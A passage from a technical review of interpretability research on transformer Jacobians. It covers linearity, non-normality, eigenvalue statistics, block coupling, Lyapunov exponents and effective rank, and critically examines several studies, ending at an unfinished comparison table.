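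Most of the increase in loss from replacing an MLP with a linear function comes from a small share of tokens. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* replaced the MLP in the thirteenth block of GPT-2 Medium with its linear fit and measured the change in loss at each token. The median increase was 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45. This fits the conjecture of Razzhigaev and colleagues that strongly nonlinear processing is rare but important. They found that fitting errors were related to the type of token, but in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* the type of token explained at most 1.3% of the variation in loss. A list of tokens that needed the MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles did not help predict which ones needed it in other articles, so the same word can need the nonlinearity in one context and not in another.

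### Why the ranking depends on the measurement and the size of the change

The source of nonlinearity that appears largest depends on how nonlinearity is measured. Attention appears largest when the linear map takes only one token as input. If the attention weights and normalization scales are given, as in the decomposition by Mickus and colleagues, all of the remaining nonlinearity is in the MLP. On the direct path from a component to the logits, the final normalization is the only nonlinear operation, so it accounts for all of the 49% error in GPT-2 small.

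For changes that pass through several blocks, normalization seems to matter less. Baroni and colleagues tested this with *attribution patching*, which uses the gradient to estimate the effect of an activation patch without running it. This is a first-order prediction for a large change, since a patch replaces an entire vector. Researchers had often blamed the method's errors on LayerNorm, whose gradient vanishes along the activation. But on 480 prompts that ask the model to pick the right person's name, the errors in GPT-2 small were about the same with and without LayerNorm, so most of the error must come from attention and the MLPs, at least for this small model and task. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuning used to remove LayerNorm may have changed those parts as well.

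Attention can cause large errors in a linear approximation while normalization is still almost linear, as a rough calculation shows. With $d = 4096$, normalized vectors have length 64, so a perpendicular perturbation a tenth as long as the activation moves the normalized vector by about 6.4. The Jacobian of RMSNorm predicts this move to within 5%. Suppose that an attention head's score for one position is 5 higher than its score for another, and that this difference is linear in the normalized vector, with a gradient of length 1. If the perturbation points against the gradient, the difference falls to −1.4. The weight on the first position then drops from 0.993 to 0.20, while the softmax derivative predicts a drop of only 0.04. If the perturbation points in a random direction, the score difference typically changes by about 0.1, and the prediction is accurate.

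The MLP's errors build up more gradually. The random perturbation also shifts the input of each hidden unit by about 0.1 if the unit's input weights have length 1. In a layer with thousands of units, some are always close enough to the bend in the activation function for this shift to matter, and their number rises with the size of the perturbation. Each unit affects only a small part of the output, whereas a head that switches from one position to another can replace its whole output. Sharp changes are therefore easiest to explain through the softmax, but a calculation for a single head cannot show that attention causes the plateaus in real models. Showing that requires experiments that freeze the outputs of attention or the MLPs while the activation changes.

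## The Jacobian of a single block

The Jacobians of normalization, attention and the MLP combine with the skip connections to give the block's Jacobian, $J = I + R$, where $R$ is the Jacobian of the update. Its structure in a trained model depends partly on which outputs researchers differentiate and with respect to which inputs.

### One token or the whole text

A block turns the vectors at all $n$ positions of a text into $n$ new vectors, so its full Jacobian has $nd$ rows and $nd$ columns. It consists of one $d \times d$ matrix for every pair of positions. Let $J_{st}$ be the matrix that maps a small change at position $s$ to the resulting change at position $t$:

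$$J_{tt} = I + R_{tt}, \qquad J_{st} = R_{st} \text{ for } s < t, \qquad J_{st} = 0 \text{ for } s > t .$$

The identity appears only when $s = t$, because the skip connection copies each vector to its own position. The matrices for $s > t$ are zero because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. $J_{tt}$ therefore gives the whole first-order effect of a change at the last position. A change at an earlier position also affects later positions through the matrices $R_{st}$.

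For 100 tokens and a width of 4,096, the full Jacobian has 168 billion entries and would take up about 670 gigabytes. Jaca and colleagues estimated the largest singular values of the attention sublayers' Jacobians in a 1.5-billion-parameter model without building the matrices. They started from a random perturbation of the whole text and multiplied it 50 times by the Jacobian and its transpose, which turns the perturbation towards the direction that attention stretches most. The largest singular value was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

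They attribute amplification in attention to changes in the attention weights, arguing that fixed weights can only mix perturbations. That is true of each receiving position, because its weights sum to 1, but not of the whole text. If $N$ positions all attend only to the first token, a change in that token's value vector appears $N$ times in the output, and the combined change is $\sqrt N$ times as long as the original. Amplification that grows with the square root of the text's length could therefore come from the linear part of attention.

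Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, computed $R_{st}$ for separate pairs of positions in real prompts. Fernando and Guitchounts computed $J_{tt}$ with the token alone in its context, which leaves out the other positions and also changes the MLP's input. In a real text, most of what attention adds to a token may come from earlier tokens. Without them, attention adds a different vector, so the MLP's Jacobian is evaluated at an input that does not occur in the real run.

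### Singular values, eigenvalues and non-normal matrices

Singular values describe what one pass through the block does to a perturbation, and the average of their squares is the average squared growth of a perturbation in a random direction. Eigenvalues describe what happens when the same matrix acts repeatedly. A real eigenvalue of 0.5 halves its eigenvector each time. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs $a \pm ib$, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which the matrix turns vectors while stretching or shrinking them.

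Adding the identity to $R$ raises every eigenvalue by exactly 1, but there is no such rule for the singular values, as Jaca and colleagues point out. The length of the new perturbation depends on the angle between $\delta$ and $R\delta$:

$$\|J\delta\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + \|R\delta\|^2 + 2\,\delta^\top R\,\delta .$$

If $R\delta$ is half as long as $\delta$, the perturbation grows by a factor of 1.5 when the two point the same way and by 1.12 when they are perpendicular. It shrinks to half its length when they point in opposite directions.

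A *normal* matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors. Symmetric matrices and rotations are examples. The singular values of a normal matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so both give the same picture of growth. In a *non-normal* matrix they can disagree completely:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, which suggests that $A$ halves everything. But $A$ maps $(0, 1)$ to $(10, 0.5)$, and its singular values are about 10.02 and 0.025. The halving does win in the end if $A$ keeps acting:

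| Number of times $A$ has acted on (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the result | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

A transformer applies each block once, and the next block has different weights, so the eventual decay may never happen. The eigenvalues of separate blocks also do not determine the growth over several blocks. For example, $A$ and its transpose both have two eigenvalues of 0.5, but their product has an eigenvalue of about 100.

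Eigenvalues of strongly non-normal matrices are also sensitive to small changes in the entries. Changing the zero in the lower left corner of $A$ to −0.001 turns the eigenvalues into $0.5 \pm 0.1i$, although the singular values hardly change.

The *Henrici departure* measures how far a matrix is from normal:

$$\delta(J) = \frac{\sqrt{\|J\|_F^2 - \sum_i |\lambda_i|^2}}{\|J\|_F},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. It is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.998 for $A$. The eigenvalues account for a share $1 - \delta^2$ of the matrix's squared size, which for $A$ is half a percent.

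### From early to late blocks

Fernando and Guitchounts measured non-normality in every block of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Besides the Henrici departure, they used a score called *self-alignment*, the overlap between the 64 input directions that $J$ stretches most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 for two random sets in 4,096 dimensions.

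In Llama, self-alignment rises from about 0.04 in the third block to 0.70 in the thirtieth, while the Henrici departure falls from 0.91 to 0.47. The eigenvalues thus account for about 17% of the Jacobian's squared size in the third block and 78% in the thirtieth. The share of eigenvalues larger than 1 in size, which Fernando and Guitchounts report as 17% to 30% in the middle blocks, is therefore a poor guide to how much these blocks amplify perturbations, since a matrix like $A$ can amplify them without having any such eigenvalue.

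The paper's description of the early blocks as "near-pure rotators" is misleading, because a pure rotation is a normal matrix with a Henrici departure of 0, and the early blocks have a departure of 0.91. Their low self-alignment shows that they respond most to one set of directions and write the result into another.

The *condition number*, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is around a million in Llama's first five blocks, drops to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle, and climbs back to between 100,000 and a million in the last twelve. Most of this change comes from the smallest singular value, which becomes very small at both ends of the network, while the largest stays comparatively stable from the middle onwards. Although late blocks are nearly symmetric, they still almost erase perturbations in some directions.

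The trend towards symmetry has a simple cause. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the identity and scored $R$ alone, its self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth in Llama. Meanwhile the size of $R$ relative to $J$, measured as $\|R\|_F/\|J\|_F$, fell from 0.963 to 0.518. The update's Jacobian remains non-normal throughout, but late in the network it is small enough for the identity to dominate the sum. A two-dimensional example behaves the same way:

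$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & r \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & r \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| $r$ | $\|R\|_F/\|J\|_F$ | Self-alignment of $R$ | Self-alignment of $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.85 |

Here $R$ always reads from the second coordinate and writes to the first, and only its size changes. Fernando and Guitchounts' measurements show that the identity explains the rising symmetry, although they write that scoring $R$ separately rules this out. The symmetry of the whole block, like its linearity score, comes largely from the skip connection.

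Adding the identity shifts the eigenvalues but leaves the non-normal part of the matrix unchanged, so the normalized Henrici departure of $R$ equals that of $J$ divided by $\|R\|_F/\|J\|_F$. If the first and last values of the two measures come from the same blocks, the departure of $R$ is about 0.94 near the start of the network and 0.91 near the end, so what the block computes is almost as non-normal late in the network as it is early on.

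### What training changes

OLMo's developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, including the random weights at step 0, and Fernando and Guitchounts used these as a control. The table gives the mean self-alignment of $J$ in three stretches of each network. For the 32-block models, the early stretch is the first 5 blocks and the late stretch is the last 12.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
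|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

In the untrained model, every block except the first is nearly symmetric. The eigenvalues of these blocks cluster tightly around 1, as they would if $R$ were small, which would make $J$ close to the identity whatever the structure of $R$. Training therefore does not create the symmetry of the late blocks. It lowers the average self-alignment in all three stretches, most of all in the middle one, but raises the first block's from 0.016 to at least 0.28.

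This control exists only for OLMo, which has the mildest gradient of the three trained models. The much lower early scores of Llama and Gemma may reflect differences in design as well as in training. Fernando and Guitchounts computed self-alignment and eigenvalues from the average of 1,000 Jacobians, one per passage. Averaging leaves the identity unchanged but partly cancels the parts of $R$ that vary between passages. The Jacobian for a single passage may therefore be less symmetric than the average, especially in blocks whose response depends strongly on the input.

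### Complex eigenvalues are what chance predicts

Fernando and Guitchounts also found that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, in every model and at every layer. They conclude that trained transformers process information through rotations that an analysis of singular values cannot detect. But almost any large real matrix without symmetry has mostly complex eigenvalues. An $n \times n$ matrix of independent, normally distributed entries has about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ real eigenvalues on average (*How many zeros of a random polynomial are real?*). That is 51 for $n = 4096$ and 40 for Gemma's width of 2,560, so about 98.8% and 98.4% of the eigenvalues would be complex by chance.

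The number of real eigenvalues varies little from one random matrix to the next. The variance quoted in *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016) implies a standard deviation of about 5.5 at this size. *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves the same rate for matrices whose entries are all 1 or −1, so the result is not limited to normally distributed entries. If the 98% were exact, Llama's average Jacobian would have about 82 real eigenvalues, slightly more than a random matrix.

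The skip connection does not change this comparison, because adding 1 to a complex eigenvalue leaves it complex. If $R$ is a random matrix a hundredth as large as the identity, then $I + R$ is almost symmetric and barely turns any vector, but it has as many complex eigenvalues as $R$. The late blocks can therefore be nearly symmetric and still have 98% complex eigenvalues, although an exactly symmetric matrix has none.

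The sizes of the rotation angles would be more informative than the number of complex pairs. Fernando and Guitchounts counted an eigenvalue as complex if its imaginary part exceeded one millionth. A pair at $1 \pm 0.01i$ passes this threshold but turns its plane by only 0.6° per pass, while a pair at $0.8 \pm 0.6i$ turns it by 37°. Their plots show that training spreads the eigenvalues out from a tight cluster around 1, which is better evidence of learned structure than the 98% figure.

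### Whether different blocks use the same directions

Aubry and colleagues asked a different question, namely whether the Jacobians of different blocks share their leading singular vectors. *Residual Alignment* (2024) had reported such sharing in ResNets, image classifiers that also have skip connections. For transformers, Aubry and colleagues compare two Jacobians in three steps:

1. Decompose each $R$ into singular values, input directions $V$ and output directions $U$, and keep the top $K$ of each.
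2. Apply the first Jacobian, $R_l$, to the input directions of the second, and express the result in the second's output directions. This gives a $K \times K$ matrix $M = U_{l'}^\top R_l V_{l'}$.
3. Compare $M$ with $S_l$, the diagonal matrix of the top $K$ singular values of $R_l$. If the two Jacobians share their directions, in the same order, then $M = S_l$.

The *coupling* score is

$$c_K = 1 - \frac{\|M - S_l\|_F}{\sigma_1 + \cdots + \sigma_K},$$

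where $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_K$ are the entries of $S_l$. Suppose $K = 1$ and $R_l$ triples the first coordinate and leaves the second as it is. If the other Jacobian also acts most strongly from the first coordinate to the first, the score is 1. If it acts most strongly from the second to the second, $M$ is 1 instead of 3 and the score is 0.33. If it acts from the first to the second, the score is 0.

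For larger $K$, the formula can give high scores even to unrelated Jacobians. When $M$ is zero and all $K$ singular values are equal, the score is $1 - 1/\sqrt K$, or 0.68 for $K = 10$ and 0.95 for $K = 410$. When one singular value is much larger than the rest, the score for unrelated Jacobians is close to 0. A model can therefore score higher than another because its singular values are more even, even if its directions are no better aligned.

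In the trained models that Aubry and colleagues examined, $M$ was close to diagonal when they compared the same token across blocks, and also when they compared the effects that different tokens have on themselves, in the same or different blocks. The effects of one token on another were aligned for some pairs of tokens and much less for others. Untrained models showed none of this alignment. Across the saved checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling grew throughout training and became strongest between neighbouring blocks. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) later adapted the coupling score to compare Jacobians of Gemma 2 2B at different inputs.

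### The correlation with benchmark scores

The suite contained more than 30 models with 117 million to 70 billion parameters, from families including Llama 2 and 3, Falcon, MPT, Mistral, Gemma, Phi, OLMo, Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2. For each model, Aubry and colleagues averaged the coupling between all pairs of blocks at the last token, with $K$ set to a tenth of the model's width. They compared this average with the model's score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the mean of six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Coupling accounted for 80% of the variation in scores between models ($R^2 = 0.80$, $p \approx 10^{-9}$). It predicted scores better than parameter count, number of layers or width did, and the relationship held for other choices of $K$.

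The correlation is strong, but the models are not independent data points. At an $R^2$ of 0.80, a p-value of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to about 25 models, and many of those in the suite are closely related, such as Llama 2 and the CodeLlama models derived from it. The amount of training is an obvious alternative explanation. Coupling grows during training, so it may be high in good models because they were trained for longer. Pythia 12B was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and scores 38.8, while the smaller Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion and scores 62.4. The measurements also contain some noise, because hardware limits forced Aubry and colleagues to compress the weights of models between 7 and 13 billion parameters to compute the Jacobians, and they used only a subset of the prompts.

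An experiment with vision transformers has the same difficulty. Aubry and colleagues trained three small ones on CIFAR-10 and varied how often training skipped a block at random. Coupling and test accuracy, measured at checkpoints during training, had an $R^2$ of 0.93. But accuracy rises as training proceeds, so any quantity that also rises will correlate highly with it across checkpoints. A better test would add a term to the training objective that raises coupling directly, and compare models trained for the same time on the same data.

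The correlation therefore supports using coupling as an indicator of how well trained a model is, at least among models of that generation. Aubry and colleagues also propose that coupling explains why engineers can merge, delete or reorder blocks with little damage, but they did not test this on any of those operations.

They also offer a mechanism for the way token vectors move through the network. If every block had the same $R$, with matching input and output directions, a token's vector would evolve approximately as

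$$x_L = (I + R)^L x_0 ,$$

and a vector along one of the shared directions would grow exponentially in a straight line. They do find roughly exponential growth in the length of the stream in most models. Normalization makes the equation an unlikely explanation, however, because it leads each sublayer's Jacobian to map the vector itself to almost zero. The growth must then come mainly from the offset in the first-order approximation, which the equation omits.

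The assumption that input and output directions match also fits badly with the low self-alignment of $R$ in Llama. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the leading output directions of each block's $R$ with the leading input directions of the next. The overlap in Llama was 0.019, barely above the 0.016 expected by chance. In trained OLMo it averaged 0.060 and reached 0.15 in some middle blocks. Both studies can be right if successive blocks have similar input directions and similar output directions, but the input directions overlap little with the output directions.

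Aubry and colleagues use "linear" in another sense, to describe the path that a token's vector takes through the layers. To compute their *line-shape score*, they rescale each of the $L$ steps to length 1, add them up, and divide $L$ by the length of the sum. A straight path scores 1. Trained models average 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. In a network of 32 blocks, steps at right angles to one another would score 5.7, and a score of 4.25 requires an average cosine of only about 0.025 between steps. Training straightens the paths, but the steps still point in very different directions.

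## How small perturbations grow or shrink across depth

The Jacobian of one block gives the effect of a small perturbation on the next activation. To follow the perturbation further, we multiply the Jacobians in order, each evaluated at the activation that the model actually reaches at that block:

$$P_K = J_{K-1}\cdots J_1 J_0, \qquad \delta_K \approx P_K\,\delta_0 .$$

The *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* turns the total growth over $K$ blocks into an average rate per block:

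$$\lambda = \frac1K \ln\frac{\|\delta_K\|}{\|\delta_0\|}.$$

A perturbation that becomes 20 times as long over 30 blocks has an exponent of 0.1, so it grows by about 10.5% per block. A perturbation with a negative exponent shrinks. The exponent depends on the perturbation's direction, and $P_K$ has one exponent, $\ln\sigma_i/K$, for each of its singular values. In physics, the Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this rate as time goes to infinity. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that this limit doesn't exist for a transformer, because it has finitely many layers.

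The exponents of single blocks don't determine the exponent of the whole stack. Suppose one block triples the first coordinate and divides the second by 3, and the next block does the reverse. Each has a largest exponent of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, but their product is the identity, with an exponent of 0. If both blocks instead triple the first coordinate and divide the second by 3, their product multiplies the first by 9, and the largest exponent per block stays at 1.10. The largest singular value of a product equals the product of the blocks' largest singular values only if each block maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next block stretches most.

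### Growth relative to the stream

The residual stream itself gets longer with depth. Gupta and colleagues measured this growth in seven models, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes it as well known for pre-normalization transformers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason. If each block adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so after $L$ blocks the stream has an expected squared length of $L$ and a length of about $\sqrt L$. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), real updates can also point partly along the stream, which makes it grow faster.

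Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, measured perturbation growth in a 40-block model that they call Qwen2-14B. The average vector grew in length by a factor of 1.32 per block up to the ninth layer and 1.08 per block from there to the 38th. Over those later layers alone, its length increased by a factor of about 8.

As the residual stream grows, a perturbation must grow with it to keep turning the activation by the same angle, and the next sublayer responds to that angle. If every block doubled its input, all perturbations would have an exponent of $\ln 2$, but no activation would change direction. If every block passed a perturbation on unchanged and added an independent update of length 1, the exponent would be 0, but by the 32nd update the perturbation's size relative to the stream would be 18% of what it was after the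 first.

The natural correction subtracts the growth of the stream. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, does this for each block:

$$\tilde\Lambda_\ell = \ln\sigma_\ell - \ln\frac{\|x^{\ell+1}\|}{\|x^\ell\|},$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ is the largest singular value of the block's Jacobian and $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at its input. A block that only rescales its input has a relative exponent of 0.

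### Order and chaos in random networks

The theory of *signal propagation* asks what happens to small differences between inputs in a network with random weights, before any training. Poole and colleagues worked it out for wide, fully connected networks in 2016. If the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs to each unit, each layer multiplies the average squared distance between two nearby inputs by

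$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\;\mathbb E\!\left[\phi'\big(\sqrt{Q^*}\,G\big)^2\right].$$

Here $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function, $G$ is a standard normal variable, and $Q^*$ is the value that the average squared input to a unit approaches with depth. The two inputs converge when $\chi_1 < 1$, the network's *ordered* phase, and separate when $\chi_1 > 1$, its *chaotic* phase.

For ReLU the slope is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, so $\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2/2$ and the boundary lies at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. Over 50 layers, a distance grows about elevenfold at $\chi_1 = 1.1$ and shrinks to 7% of its original size at $\chi_1 = 0.9$. In both cases little of the original relation between inputs survives, which explains why Schoenholz and colleagues could train very deep networks only near the boundary. Pennington and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, that all the singular values of the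 input-output Jacobian be close to 1, and a later study used it to train convolutional networks with 10,000 layers.

Skip connections make the boundary less important because they turn exponential growth or decay into much slower polynomial change. The theory also describes growth in the average direction, whereas Farid's exponent describes growth in the direction that is stretched most. Even in the simplest case, a large random matrix that preserves the average squared length of a vector has a largest singular value of about 2, so its largest exponent is about ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

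The averages can carry over to trained models surprisingly well. Jaca and colleagues used the same kind of independence assumption to derive a formula for the average squared stretch of a SwiGLU MLP from the sizes of its weight matrices and activations. The formula tracked the exact value at nearly every layer of a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the main discrepancy in the second and third layers. But the theory assumes that the directions of different layers are unrelated, and a product of Jacobians depends heavily on whether they are.

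### What training does to the exponents

Farid measured exponents at saved checkpoints of two small models, Pythia-70M with 6 blocks and Pythia-160M with 12, and averaged them over eight prompts. Each block acts on the residual stream of all 16 tokens in a text, so the measurement includes the effect of one position on another. Farid also computed the *coherence* $\kappa$, which is the logarithm of the whole stack's largest singular value, divided by the sum of the logarithms of each block's largest singular value. It is 1 when the output direction each block stretches most lines up with the input direction the next block stretches most.

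The first three rows of the table are Farid's measurements, and the last two are estimates derived from them. Dividing the whole-stack exponent by $\kappa$ gives the average exponent per block before the correction. The difference between this average and the relative exponent is the growth of the stream.

| Quantity, per block | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
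| Average relative exponent | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence $\kappa$ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Growth of the stream (estimate) | 0.55 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Whole stack minus stream growth (estimate) | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Training makes individual blocks much more sensitive. In the trained 160M model, a typical block stretches its most sensitive direction by a factor of about 9 beyond the growth of the stream, compared with 1.8 before training. In the 70M model, the deepest block's sensitivity fell from 0.53 to 0.22 at step 128 before sensitivity began to rise in all the blocks. Block sensitivity was still rising at the last checkpoint, whereas the 70M model's whole-stack exponent had settled by step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training.

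Farid concludes that the blocks become more expansive while their directions become less aligned, so the forward pass as a whole stretches perturbations only moderately. The stretching is moderate only with the correction. Without it, the 160M model stretches its most sensitive direction about 220-fold before training and about 1,000-fold after. With it, the factor is roughly 8 before training and 4 after. This fall is uncertain because the inputs to the estimate are rounded, but the estimate gives no evidence that training makes the whole stack more sensitive relative to its own activations.

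Farid's values also depend on text length, since the stretch of attention sublayers grows with the number of tokens. The coherence $\kappa$ would be well below 1 even if each block kept its singular values but had random directions, so without a comparison to that baseline we can't tell whether a coherence of 0.22 reflects any alignment.

### How many directions get through

The largest exponent gives the growth rate along only one direction. The differences between exponents determine how unevenly perturbations grow across directions, because the ratio of two singular values of $P_K$ is $e^{K(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)}$. Over 32 blocks, a difference of 0.1 between two exponents makes one singular value about 25 times the other. Multiplying many Jacobians therefore tends to concentrate the response in a few directions, unless the blocks are all close to the identity or their uneven stretching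 cancels.

Fernando and Guitchounts measured this concentration with the *effective rank* of the product of all the Jacobians from block $\ell$ to the end:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The effective rank equals $n$ when $n$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is about 436 for the last block alone and 6.7 for all 32 blocks together. In Gemma 4 E4B, it is 5.9 for all 42 blocks. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the full product is about 326 with random weights and about 42 after training, though another calculation in the paper gives 55.5 for the same trained product.

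Fernando and Guitchounts write that of Llama's 4,096 input directions "only about seven survive end-to-end", and that this limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry from the embedding to the output. The effective rank doesn't support either statement. A matrix with one singular value of 140 and 4,095 singular values equal to 1 has an effective rank of 6.7, the same as Llama's, but it doesn't shrink any direction.

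The effective rank measures how strongly the largest singular values dominate the others. In the second example, a random perturbation has only about 1/64 of its length along the favoured direction, but that part grows to 2.2 times the length of everything else. Different random perturbations would therefore produce similar changes at the end of the network. The effective rank cannot show which directions survive, because multiplying the whole matrix by any constant leaves it unchanged. For that we would need the absolute singular values and a threshold, such as the smallest change that affects the next-token probabilities.

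Llama's singular values differ from those in the example. In the plots, the leading ones fall by orders of magnitude, so the concentration is real. But the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values at each step for all of Llama's spectra and for OLMo's products. This caps the effective rank at 512 and removes the many small values that the example depends on. With the same cutoff, the example's effective rank would be 1.3 instead of 6.7.

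The cut also affects the comparison with random weights. Without it, the last block of untrained OLMo has an effective rank of about 4,006, so the effective rank of 326 for the full untrained product is probably due more to the cut than to the model. The paper's claim that training lowers the rank by two orders of magnitude is based on comparing the trained product of 32 blocks with that single untrained block.

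Two further restrictions come from the Jacobians. Each block processes one token on its own, so the product leaves out any effect that reaches the output through other positions. The Jacobian also describes small changes around one activation. Even if only seven directions mattered around each activation, the directions could differ between texts and together carry far more than seven features.

### Removing the non-normal part

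To find the cause of the concentration, Fernando and Guitchounts changed the matrices and multiplied them again. Any square matrix has a *Schur form* $J = Q(\Lambda + N)Q^*$, where $Q$ is unitary (a rotation that may involve complex numbers), $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues on its diagonal, and $N$ has entries only above the diagonal. $N$ is zero when $J$ is normal, so scaling $N$ changes how non-normal a block is without changing its eigenvalues. As controls, they also replaced $N$ with a random matrix of the same size in one test and gave each block a random $Q$ in another.

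| Effective rank of the full product | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B, trained | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ removed | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
| As trained | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| $N$ doubled | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| $N$ replaced with a random matrix | 216 | 349 | not reported |
| Random $Q$ for each block | 16.5 | 305 | not reported |

Removing $N$ makes the effective rank about six times as high in all three models, and doubling $N$ concentrates the response further. The size of $N$ alone cannot explain this, since a random matrix of equal size raises the effective rank. The trained structure of $N$ is responsible for much of the concentration, but not all of it in Llama and Gemma, where the products still have effective ranks of only about 40 without $N$.

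The control with a random $Q$ leaves each block's singular values and eigenvalues unchanged and only breaks the relation between its directions and those of the other blocks. In OLMo the concentration then almost disappears, so it comes from how the blocks line up. In Llama most of it remains, so the uneven stretching inside each block is enough to produce most of it. This agrees with the alignment between neighbouring blocks, which was above chance in the middle of OLMo and close to chance in Llama.

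Fernando and Guitchounts also tried to rule out the skip connection as the source by repeating the procedure on $R = J - I$, scaling the non-normal part of $R$ and then adding the identity back. The results were nearly the same, but this check leaves the role of the skip connection untested because both procedures build the same matrix. Subtracting the identity only shifts the eigenvalues, so $R$ has the Schur form $Q(\Lambda - I + N)Q^*$ with the same $Q$ and $N$. The small differences in the reported ratios, such as 7.7 against 6.4 for Llama, presumably come from the numerical calculation.

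All of these changes were made to Jacobians averaged over 1,000 passages, and a product of averages can differ from the product for every individual passage. Suppose one block stretches a direction by 1.5 on half the passages and by 0.5 on the other half, and the next block does the opposite. Together they stretch it by 0.75 on every passage, but the product of their averages is 1.

### Following one perturbation through the layers

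Jaca and colleagues separated a block's effect on perturbations into its parts, using a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model distilled from a larger one, and repeated the analysis on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini. They found these contributions:

- The MLP's largest singular value is above 1 at every layer, and its average squared stretch is above 1 everywhere except in the first few. Both rise towards the end of the network.
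- Attention also stretches some perturbations at every layer. The entropy of its weights stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum, so the weights were never close to all falling on one position, and changes in them contributed throughout.
- Normalization counteracts this growth.
- The skip connection carries the whole perturbation forward, including the part that normalization hides from the sublayers.

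One paper describes attention and the MLP as stretching the space of activations and normalization as folding it, by analogy with chaotic systems, where repeated stretching and folding keeps trajectories bounded while neighbouring points separate. The analogy is loose because normalization acts only on the input to each sublayer, and the residual stream passes through unnormalized until the final normalization. Normalization also doesn't always shrink a perturbation, since it enlarges the part perpendicular to the activation when the activation's norm is small. A stretch above 1 in the MLP alone therefore doesn't show that the block as a whole enlarges a typical perturbation.

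To test the parts together, Jaca and colleagues added small random vectors to one token's embedding and tracked the length of the resulting change. It grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and fell in the last layers. In the middle layers, the change was proportional to the size of the perturbation, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007 (exact proportionality gives 1). This supports the use of Jacobians for perturbations of this size. For smaller perturbations, the change stopped shrinking because 16-bit rounding errors were larger than the perturbation.

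Jaca and colleagues interpret the late decrease as the model settling on a sharper prediction. The residual stream itself could also be getting shorter, as Li and colleagues observed in the last layer of their Qwen model. Dividing the measurement by the stream's length at each layer would distinguish between these explanations.

Li and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion, that shallow layers mostly shrink perturbations and deep layers enlarge them. To calculate their *quasi-Lyapunov exponent* between two layers, they take the logarithm of a tiny perturbation's growth factor and divide it by the number of layers between them, as for an ordinary finite-time exponent. They also define a version in which the perturbation is a small percentage of the activation, but the next attention sublayer wouldn't respond to such a change because it only rescales the activation.

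Li and colleagues used neither definition in their experiment. They changed a single coordinate of one token's vector, by 0.01 or by 1% of its value, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39, for the input "Cats are animals". They then compared the change in each output coordinate with the change they had made, and labelled the coordinate divergent if the ratio was above 1. This test can miss growth. If a perturbation of length 1 becomes ten times as long and spreads evenly over the model's 5,120 coordinates, each coordinate changes by only 0.14, so all of them would be labelled convergent. The shift from convergent to divergent could mean that late blocks concentrate their response in fewer coordinates or that their response is larger, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

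The next table compares what the four studies measured.

| Study | Perturbation | Measure of growth | Corrected for the stream's growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
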